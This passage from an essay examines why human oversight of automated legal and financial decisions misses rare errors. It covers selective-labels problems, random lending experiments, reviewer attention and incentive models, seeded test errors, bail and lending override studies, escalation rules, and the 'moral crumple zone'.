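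*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses the same problem with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. If an algorithm would release some of the people whom judges jailed, the court's records can't show how many of them would have returned.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example that shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. In a loan version of the example, a lender knows the outcomes for 25% of applicants, half of whom defaulted. One model predicts that everyone will default and another that nobody will. Each is wrong about half of the known cases. If everyone else would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 87.5% of all applicants and the second about 12.5%. If everyone else would have defaulted, the figures are reversed.

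Testing a model only on accepted borrowers usually makes it look too good, because the lender has already rejected the applicants who seemed riskiest. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, by Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), the test on accepted borrowers predicted that about 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but among new applicants, 21% of the loans it approved did.

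Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution for bail, called contraction, uses differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter one releases 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm choose the 10 who seem riskiest to detain. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court with how many of the stricter judge's 80 did. They know every outcome they need because the algorithm chooses only from people the lenient judge released. For the same reason, the method can't test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge. The comparison also ignores other good reasons a judge may have for a decision, such as how serious a new crime might be.

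### Lending to a few people at random

A lender can get the missing outcomes by approving some applicants at random. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications this way. Customers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans that Monedo had approved normally.

Monedo normally accepted 20–40% of applicants. If the two groups of loans are otherwise comparable, 73–84% of the people it would have refused would have defaulted, and roughly one in five would have repaid. Most of those refusals were reasonable, since a lender can't profitably lend to a group in which four in five default. The random loans are mainly useful for finding smaller groups, such as people with short credit histories, who repay much more often than the model predicts. They would not reveal a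 rare fault, because if 1 refusal in 1,000 came from a corrupted file, the 1,967 loans would include only about two such cases.

The random loans included about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal ones. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 in their profit estimates. If Monedo recovered nothing from the extra bad loans, the experiment would have cost about $200,000, or $100 per random loan. The same approach would be far more expensive with mortgages and would harm borrowers who took on debts they could not repay. Releasing defendants at random would put other people at risk.

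*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests offering a very small loan or a card with a low limit as a cheaper way to learn whether someone will repay. However, someone who repays a small loan might still default on a larger one. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the system's score by only about 0.5%, but the experiment did not measure how much cash the collector would lose once every account was settled.

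A lender can also look for outcomes that already exist, for example by asking a credit bureau whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Mansouri tested how to choose which outcomes to recover, using loans whose repayment was known but hidden for the test. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much they could affect the estimate of the largest losses, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the same share was chosen at random.

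Trading firms can more easily check a program's decision not to buy an asset, because they can still see what happens to its price. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) makes this point about cryptocurrency tokens. The price isn't exactly what the firm would have received, because a large purchase would have moved it.

### Complaints and appeals

People who receive a wrong decision often know facts that an auditor doesn't, such as what they earned or whether they paid a debt. Their complaints can expose faults that nobody thought to look for, as complaints from subpostmasters did with Horizon. But an appeal usually takes months, and a pattern of errors may take years to emerge.

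Few people go to court. In Denmark, 13 people asked a special court to reopen their cases, out of about 12,700 cases with phone data, and none had succeeded by late April 2021. Most of the others probably had no reason to apply. In Britain, more than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office and established that Horizon was at fault, but the government has since compensated more than 14,000 people, or about 28

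People contest decisions more often when doing so is easy. Equifax, for example, received 765,000 disputes a month. But it usually accepted the account of the company that had reported the entry, so a failed dispute was weak evidence that the entry was correct.

Some people don't complain because they don't know that anything is wrong. Alicia Hernandez didn't know until Wells Fargo wrote to her. Hardly anyone complains about a mistake in their favour, so complaints are of little use for finding loans that should have been refused. If each wronged person has a 1% chance of complaining, a fault that harms 100 people has a 37% chance of producing no complaints. A random audit of 1% of decisions would have the same chance of missing the fault, even if the auditors recognised every error in the decisions they checked. An organisation that receives even one justified complaint should therefore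 search its records for other people with the same problem.

A high success rate on appeal doesn't mean that most decisions are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Two lenders can have the same success rate and very different error rates:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 100 | 1,000 |
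| Appeals by correctly refused people | 25 | 250 |
| Appeals that succeed, if all are decided correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 1% | 10% |

Successful appeals show that lender A made at least 100 wrong refusals and lender B at least 1,000, but in both cases the true number is ten times as high. To estimate it, each lender would have to audit a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. With error rates this high, 300 cases would usually be enough to tell the two lenders apart.

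## Why human reviewers miss rare errors

Audits and approval steps work only if reviewers recognise errors, and reviewers of a near-perfect system often don't. A reviewer who encounters one mistake in 10,000 cases stops looking closely and has little financial reason to start again. They may also have too many cases to read, or have spent so long approving the system's work that they can no longer do that work themselves.

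### Attention

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Searchers seem to adapt to what they usually find. When they expect to find nothing, they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. Their minds also wander, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues concluded from an experiment with 60 people that this wandering is the main reason they miss rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

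Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues also found it among airport staff in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). The effect can become much stronger when items appear less than 1% of the time. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They found only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and the errors of a near-perfect system are even rarer.

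The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six, so the tumours were visible.

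The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. But lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists did worse when they believed the patients were real.

A bank that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the files contain errors could overestimate how many errors they catch in their daily work, where errors are rare. They might catch 88% of errors in the test and 70% at their desks, and nobody would notice the difference. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a radiologist may never learn of a missed cancer because the patient may leave the clinic and never return.

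These studies did not test reading a loan file, which is a different task from searching an image. The effect may also depend on how hard the errors are to see. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that in a fairly easy medical search, even novices did not miss more targets when targets were rare. Reviewers are therefore more likely to overlook a believable but wrong income than a negative house price.

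### Trust in the machine

A person who reviews an automated decision usually sees the machine's answer before forming a view of their own, and may accept it without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite research showing that people overlook problems a machine did not flag and also act on wrong advice it gave. In one study they cite, incorrect AI outputs led radiologists away from decisions they would otherwise have got right.

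Frequent requests for approval make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Citigroup trader who clicked past a list of 711 warnings was in a similar position.

People don't always defer to machines, however. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and others. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could use it performed about the same on average as those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent evidence, though they were often based on information the radiologists had already seen, which hurt their performance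 when the AI was uncertain. A reviewer can therefore both reject good advice and accept bad advice.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Naito's summary in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes these as the tasks that suit human cognition least.

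### Pay and effort

Even an attentive reviewer has to decide how hard to look. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that motivating people to look for AI errors costs more as the errors become rarer, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying better AI, dropping the reviewers and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps reviewers attentive.

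Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and the employer can't see it. In the simplest version, e is also the chance of catching an error, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. If the employer pays a reward R for each case that ends up correct, the reviewer's expected gain is

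R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

More effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at a rate of R × p and the cost at a rate of e. The reviewer therefore stops where the two rates are equal, at e = R × p.

To get an effort of 0.5 when p is 0.0001, the employer has to pay 5,000 units for every correct case. If one unit is worth $20, the most careful check takes $10 worth of the reviewer's time and trouble, and the reward is $100,000 a case. A reviewer who approves everything unread collects it 9,999 times in 10,000, and an effort of 0.5 adds only $5 to the average pay per case.

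With linear pay like this, the expected payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Yin and colleagues also prove that no other payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem, including bonuses for a high overall score and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. For reviewers who care only about average pay, the minimum payment in this general theorem still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but only with the logarithm of 1/p. Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles that minimum but raises linear pay a hundredfold.

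Spot checks on ordinary cases don't reduce the average payment either. If the employer checks 1 case in 10 and pays only for those, the reward for each checked case has to be $50,000. Fines would give the same incentive for less money, but the model doesn't allow negative pay, and few employees could afford to pay $100,000 for each error they missed.

The solution is to make errors common enough to be worth looking for. The employer plants errors, which Yin and colleagues call sentinel tasks, in a share of the cases and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer catches. The reviewer's effort then equals the share of cases with planted errors times the bonus, regardless of the AI's error rate.

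| | Reward for every correct case | Bonus for each seeded error caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which checking can change the reviewer's pay | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Payment needed for an effort of 0.5 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Average payment per case | About 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Payment needed if the AI errs in only 1 case in 100,000 | 50,000 | 10 |

Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given precision by 70–80%. But the reviewers in these tests were simulated and behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Real reviewers also care about their reputation and the people whose cases they handle, so few would stop looking merely because the calculation favours stopping.

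In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying people more for rare targets helped them find those targets but did not fully make up for their rarity. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### Time per case

A careful and well-paid reviewer still needs time. Naito states the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip some cases or rush them all. Sir Geoffrey Vos's judge with 1,000 machine-made decisions to approve is an extreme example.

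Suppose five reviewers each spend 30 hours a week checking loan decisions. At ten minutes a case, they can check 900 a week, or 45,000 in a 50-week year. If 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong and they catch 80% of the errors, they find 36 and miss 9. Now suppose the volume doubles, leaving five minutes a case, and their catch rate falls to 40%. They still find 36 errors, but they miss 54. A manager who tracks only the errors reviewers report would see no change.

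Evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotion cut the hours they could spend on each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if the load grows by a steady percentage. With fixed capacity, the time until reviewers fall behind is

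ln(C ÷ current load) ÷ ln(1 + g)

where g is the yearly growth of the load. A team with 1.5 times the capacity it needs, facing 30% growth, falls behind after about a year and a half. Doubling the team buys another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the original year and a half, and keeps working if the growth later continues. Naito therefore proposes capping the load that enters review, measured by features that a program can count, such as pages and citations. In a simulation with assumed figures, this postponed the overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone.

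The argument fits courts better than lenders, because courts can't control how many people file AI-drafted claims. A lender decides which cases go to its reviewers and can send fewer. Naito also presents the condition as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated, and a load can't grow at 30% a year indefinitely. The argument still raises the practical question of whether overseers will have time for the human oversight of high-risk systems that rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act require.

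### Fading skill

Bainbridge's other irony is that operators lose the skills they need in an emergency because the machine does the work that used to maintain those skills. A law clerk who spends years approving AI drafts may no longer know the case law well enough to notice that a draft leaves out an important precedent.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates how much practice would prevent this. Let h be the share of cases that a person works through instead of merely approving. The smallest share that keeps skill constant is

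h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, γ is how fast unused skill fades, and φ is how much a person learns from a failure. At this share, the skill gained, h × φπ, equals the skill lost, (1 − h) × γ. Bauer assumes that people learn only when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI gives them fewer lessons and they need more practice. Software developers, with an assumed AI failure rate of 30%, would have to work through 75% of cases. Radiologists, at 10%, would need 92%.

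With the software figures and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the answer is 99.9%, which would leave almost nothing to automate. That figure depends heavily on the assumption about learning, because someone who assesses a loan file unaided also learns from cases the AI would have got right. If every such case taught as much as a failure, the software figure would be about 47% at any failure rate. An employer could also train staff on a collection of old failures, which would give them years' worth of lessons in a week.

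The evidence that skill fades is suggestive but disputed. Bauer cites a study of experienced doctors who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. After they got used to AI assistance, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics have questioned whether the AI caused the fall, and the authors have published a correction.

### Whether better machines solve the problem

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), but a more reliable system can still leave fewer errors uncaught. Suppose a system errs in 1 case in 100 and its reviewers miss 30% of the errors. In 10,000 cases, 30 errors remain. If a new system errs in 1 case in 10,000 and its reviewers catch nothing, 1 error remains in the same number of cases. Anyone choosing between the two should take the new system.

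However, small improvements in an AI system can make the final decisions worse. Qi and Wang show in a mathematical model that better AI improves the joint result when people judge its ability correctly, but can worsen it over some range when they overrate the AI, because they put in too little effort. Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of decisions end up wrong. If the system's error rate falls to 2%, but the reviewers conclude that it hardly needs checking and catch only 20% of the errors, 1.6% of decisions end up wrong.

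Naito adds that the number of failures still rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. A more accurate system also doesn't help reviewers stop a shared fault, because a long run of correct decisions teaches them to trust later ones.

### Changing what reviewers see

If reviewers miss errors because they are rare, sending them fewer correct cases could help. Moehring suggests automating the decisions in which the AI is highly confident and giving people the harder ones. Suppose 10,000 cases contain 10 errors, and an automatic check picks out 200 cases that include 8 of them. Errors then make up 4% of what the reviewers read instead of 0.1%. If the reviewers miss a fifth of those 8, about 4 errors get through, counting the 2 errors outside those 200 cases. A team that read all 10,000 cases would let 3 through if it caught 70% of the errors, and 7 if it did as badly as the baggage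 game players. The automatic check gives a comparable result for a fiftieth of the reading, and the reviewers could spend the time they save on the 200 difficult files.

Naito objects that when AI verifies AI, someone has to check the AI doing the verifying. That is a reason to audit a random sample of the other 9,800 cases, not to drop the check. Some checks hardly need an audit, such as a program that looks up whether every cited case exists.

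Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and reserving work that maintains their professional skills. A suggestion from the Wharton discussion is to take the AI away occasionally. Each of these addresses a known weakness, but there is little evidence of how much they improve detection of rare errors in offices. Rotation can't help if every reviewer still sees only 1 error in 10,000 cases.

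Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several other ideas that have failed in the laboratory. Making people wait before they answer did not remove the prevalence effect, and neither did filming them or showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Results for adding a second reader are mixed, since the two people often miss the same targets.

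### Evidence on seeded errors

For years, airports have seeded errors by projecting pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. Becker and colleagues note that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. Airports use the method mainly for training and monitoring, which doesn't prove that it helps screeners find real bombs.

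Becker and colleagues tested that possibility with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. Among the ordinary trials, the researchers mixed extra ones that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. The students then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, in one experiment about 76% instead of 68%, without raising more false alarms. But when they had to look for both T and O and every extra trial contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. A lender that plants only misread payslips as test cases should therefore expect its staff to get better at spotting misread payslips, but not at spotting a debt that belongs to someone else.

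In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether one reader with many seeded targets could do better than the two readers that Australian screening uses, for the same total work. Real targets appeared in 4% of images, and the seeded ones raised the total to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, readers with seeded targets found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with targets from those without was about the same, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The groups were small, and only 13 of the initial readers were tested under both methods.

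More false alarms may be worth accepting in finance. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 foreclosures, of which 5 are wrong, and seeding raises the share of errors they catch from 70% to 90% and false alarms from 1% to 3% of correct files. On average, one more family keeps its home, and the lender has to recheck about 200 more files, which takes 67 hours at 20 minutes each.

The number of seeded errors should depend on their purpose. A few are enough to measure how often reviewers miss errors. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and suggested that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks. The radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers at that rate, so adding a few doesn't solve the problem. Improving attention seems to take far more. When Becker and colleagues added seeded trials, these made up between a sixth and a quarter of the total,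 and reviewing them takes time away from real cases.

### Seeding live decisions

Seeded errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering correct outputs or reusing errors that the system really made. Altering outputs is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes. A near-perfect system makes few real errors, and an employer will probably have found only some of them.

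The larger danger is that a seeded error goes uncaught and takes effect. Suppose a team reviews 20,000 loan decisions a year, of which 1,000 contain seeded errors and about 2 contain real ones. With an effort of 0.5, the reviewers catch one of the real errors and miss 500 of the seeded ones, which another control then has to stop. If that control fails in 1 case in 100, five false decisions go out, compared with the one real error that the exercise caught. The exercise prevents more errors than it causes only if the control fails in fewer than 1 case in 500.

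A lender can avoid most of this risk by seeding files for invented people, so that a refusal that reviewers miss harms nobody. Evans and colleagues similarly gave their mammograms invented names and numbers, blocked them from any official report, and told only radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal result about the test. A lender would also have to keep the invented borrowers out of its accounts, its reports to credit bureaus and its own error statistics.

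Courts have less room to test reviewers with planted errors. A false citation planted in a real draft ruling could be published, as the unreviewed draft from Judge Wingate's chambers was. Planting it in a copy of a closed case would be safer, although a clerk may recognise the case. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the seeded targets because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists, and a court would presumably have to be equally open with its staff.

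In trading, seeded orders should never be on a system that can reach an exchange. Knight Capital's smaller loss in 2011 began when test data reached the market.

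## When people override automated decisions

A reviewer who suspects an error must decide whether to override the system by replacing its decision with another. An override can correct an error or introduce one, and when a system is nearly always right, reviewers have far more chances to introduce errors than to correct them. Most of the evidence on which happens more often comes from lenders and American courts.

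### Bail judges who depart from the score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 such cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, which 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. A program rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

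Some judges override the program only because they are more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For example, they compared the defendants released by a judge with an 80% release rate with the 80% whom the program rated safest. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. For each score cut-off, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct of the people they released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate misconduct among everyone below the cut-off, including those in jail.

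About 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% beat the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, but in a survey they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

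### The same score in two states

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomized trial run in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. Court staff gave the judge a risk score and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signature with no deposit.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had, but seeing it did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3, an open LLM given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

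This result doesn't necessarily contradict the bail study, because the two measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the program ranked defendants. The Dane County study tested the recommendation with its own cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's. A score can rank people well and still come with a bad cut-off. The judges may also have had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, while defence lawyers in Dane County sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job and family.

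*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the same scoring system in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there were harsher than the system's recommendations. They demanded cash bail against a recommendation of release in 53% of all cases without the score and 46% with it. Each place has its own rule for turning scores into recommendations, so a finding about overrides in one court may not hold in another.

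### Overrides that pursue a different aim

A judge may also override a score because it leaves out something the judge considers important. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia, where judges began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Offenders who scored just low enough for the program to recommend an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above the cut-off. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

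The risk scores did not change how many nonviolent offenders Virginia locked up, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more often but whom courts have long considered less blameworthy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and simulations suggest that full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Counting each of these overrides as a mistake assumes that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence.

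### Lenders with a slider

Lenders' aims are easier to measure, and overrides look better in lending. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with a company whose scoring model lenders used for monthly credit decisions. A randomly chosen half of the lenders received a slider that let them adjust the score to reflect their own judgment. According to *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), departures from the recommended credit line were followed by larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. Lenders chose when to move the slider, so the gains may partly reflect which customers they picked.

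*Rise of the Machines* describes a randomized experiment in car lending in which automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did as well as the program on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex, risky ones, the loans a lender would be most tempted to send to a person.

Whether a person improves an automated decision seems to depend on that person's knowledge, interests and attitude. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied small-business loans and found that officers added more profit when they used soft information, such as an unrecorded impression of the owner, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged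 to question the AI's recommendations.

### What these averages leave out

The studies measure average results over ordinary cases, which can hide how overrides affect rare, severe errors. Suppose a system decides 100,000 cases. People's overrides add 2,400 errors that cost $500 each and prevent 3 that would have cost $1 million each. The overrides raise the error rate by 2.4 percentage points but reduce total losses by $1.8 million. A study of 1,891 of these cases, chosen at random, would have a 94% chance of including none of the three in which an override prevented a severe error. It would be just as likely to miss three severe errors that overrides had caused.

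Angelova and colleagues tried to account for severity by counting only arrests for violent crime, or by weighting each offence by its cost to society, and most judges still did worse than the program. To be cautious, however, they used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, so a murder counted as an assault. They estimated that automating the decisions would prevent about 300 offences a year and save about $2.8 million. At a cost to society of $10 million per murder, overrides that prevented even one murder a year would be worth keeping. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether the overrides prevent or cause that many.

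In Dane County, about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the judge did better than the recommendation on this measure if releasing someone who went on to commit such a crime was at most about 2.9 times as bad as needless cash bail. Many people would consider it more than three times as bad, and for them the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the recommendation was better.

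The mistakes in these studies are also mostly bad forecasts. A judge who predicts crime no better than a program may still notice that the file describes someone else, and that skill matters more when the system is nearly perfect.

### Which cases to send to a person

Escalation means sending a case from the system to a person. If a review costs c, it is worth the money when

p × d × S > c

where p is the estimated chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects it, and S is its severity. Here is the rule with invented figures for two decisions:

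| | $2,000 credit line | Eviction order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects it (d) | 70% | 70% |
| Severity (S) | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected benefit of a review | $1.40 | $28 |
| Cost of a review | $10 | $20 |
| Review if the chance of error is above | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,400 |

A lender should let the system set the credit line unless something makes an error unusually likely, but a person should review every eviction order. The severity of an error should include the harm to everyone affected. D'Amour points out that a bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant.

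The rule is misleading when d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, is low. If reviewers catch only 27% of errors, the benefit of reviewing an eviction order falls to $10.80, which is too little to justify a review under the rule. But the danger to the tenant is unchanged, so it is better to improve the review than to skip it.

The rule also leaves out the cost of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly block. Suppose they block 1 in 100 valid eviction orders, and each mistake costs the landlord $2,000 in unpaid rent. In 100,000 orders, they stop 70 wrong ones and about 1,000 valid ones. These mistakes add about $20 to the cost of each review, bringing it to $40, which is more than the $28 benefit. If reviewers could not block an order but could postpone it while a colleague checked it, and each delay cost the landlord $300, the total would be $23 and the review would be worthwhile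 again.

### When the system is confidently wrong

The easiest way to estimate p for the rule is to use the system's own confidence, but the rule then catches only errors where that confidence is low enough to trigger a review. Suppose an LLM reads tenants' payment records. A bank changes the layout of its statements, and the LLM misreads 500 tenants' payments with 99.99% reported confidence in each reading. The estimated p is 1 in 10,000, so the expected benefit of reviewing an eviction order is $2.80, and the rule sends none of the 500 cases to a person.

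An owner can guard against this by using random audits to set a minimum value for p. By the rule of three, 3,000 audits without an error are still consistent with an error rate as high as 1 in 1,000, so every eviction order would go to a person. The owner would need about 4,200 error-free audits to drop the review, and those would not show how the system performs after a software update or change of layout. Evidence from outside the system, such as a missing document, a different result from a second program or the tenant's objection, should therefore also trigger a review. For irreversible decisions, reviewing every case may be simpler.

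### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

A person can have the formal right to override a system but be unable to exercise it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions (which fatigue can remove), and the motivation to do the job properly. To meet these requirements in legal and financial decisions, reviewers need authority, time, a separate source of information and protection from blame.

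A reviewer has authority if their objection stops the decision. The Danish police districts that questioned the phone data lacked this authority because they could not make anyone investigate.

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. Faas and colleagues gave groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The research on rare targets shows that extra time alone won't make people attentive.

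Information from outside the system matters most when the system's input is wrong. If a credit file contains someone else's debt, a reviewer who reads only that file will agree with the system, but one who phones the applicant may discover the mistake. Forming a view before seeing the system's answer also helps. In two legal experiments described in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged more accurately when they decided before seeing a wrong AI assessment. When the AI was right, seeing its answer first seemed to help in the first experiment, but there was no significant benefit in the larger second one.

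Agreeing with an automated recommendation is usually safer for the decision-maker, who is then less likely to be blamed for a mistake. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score helps the judge defend a release. Albright's Kentucky study, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because they reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain when the vote was near, with little change in misconduct.

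Fear of blame can also discourage a reviewer from stopping a wrong eviction, because the reviewer is held responsible for an override that turns out badly, while the system is blamed for an error that everyone approved. An employer can reduce this pressure by judging reviewers on what they knew at the time and by auditing the decisions they accepted as well as those they changed.

### The moral crumple zone

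If reviewers lack these conditions but still have to sign, their signatures mainly protect the organisation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and protect the technology and its owner, despite having little control over what happened. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

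Suppose a clerk must approve 400 eviction orders in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The program misreads a payment, the clerk approves the resulting order, and the tenant sues. Because the log shows the clerk's name and the time of approval, the company disciplines the clerk and keeps using the program. This is unfair to the clerk, and it ends the investigation before anyone finds the fault, so the next clerk approves an order with the same kind of error.

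Britain's subpostmasters were in an even worse position, since they were blamed for shortfalls created by software they could not inspect. Some people who take the blame for a machine are not crumple zones, because they had the power to catch its errors. Judge Wingate, for example, had the authority to hold back his corrected order and could have had someone look up the cited case, which did not exist.

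### Before the decision, on request, or twice

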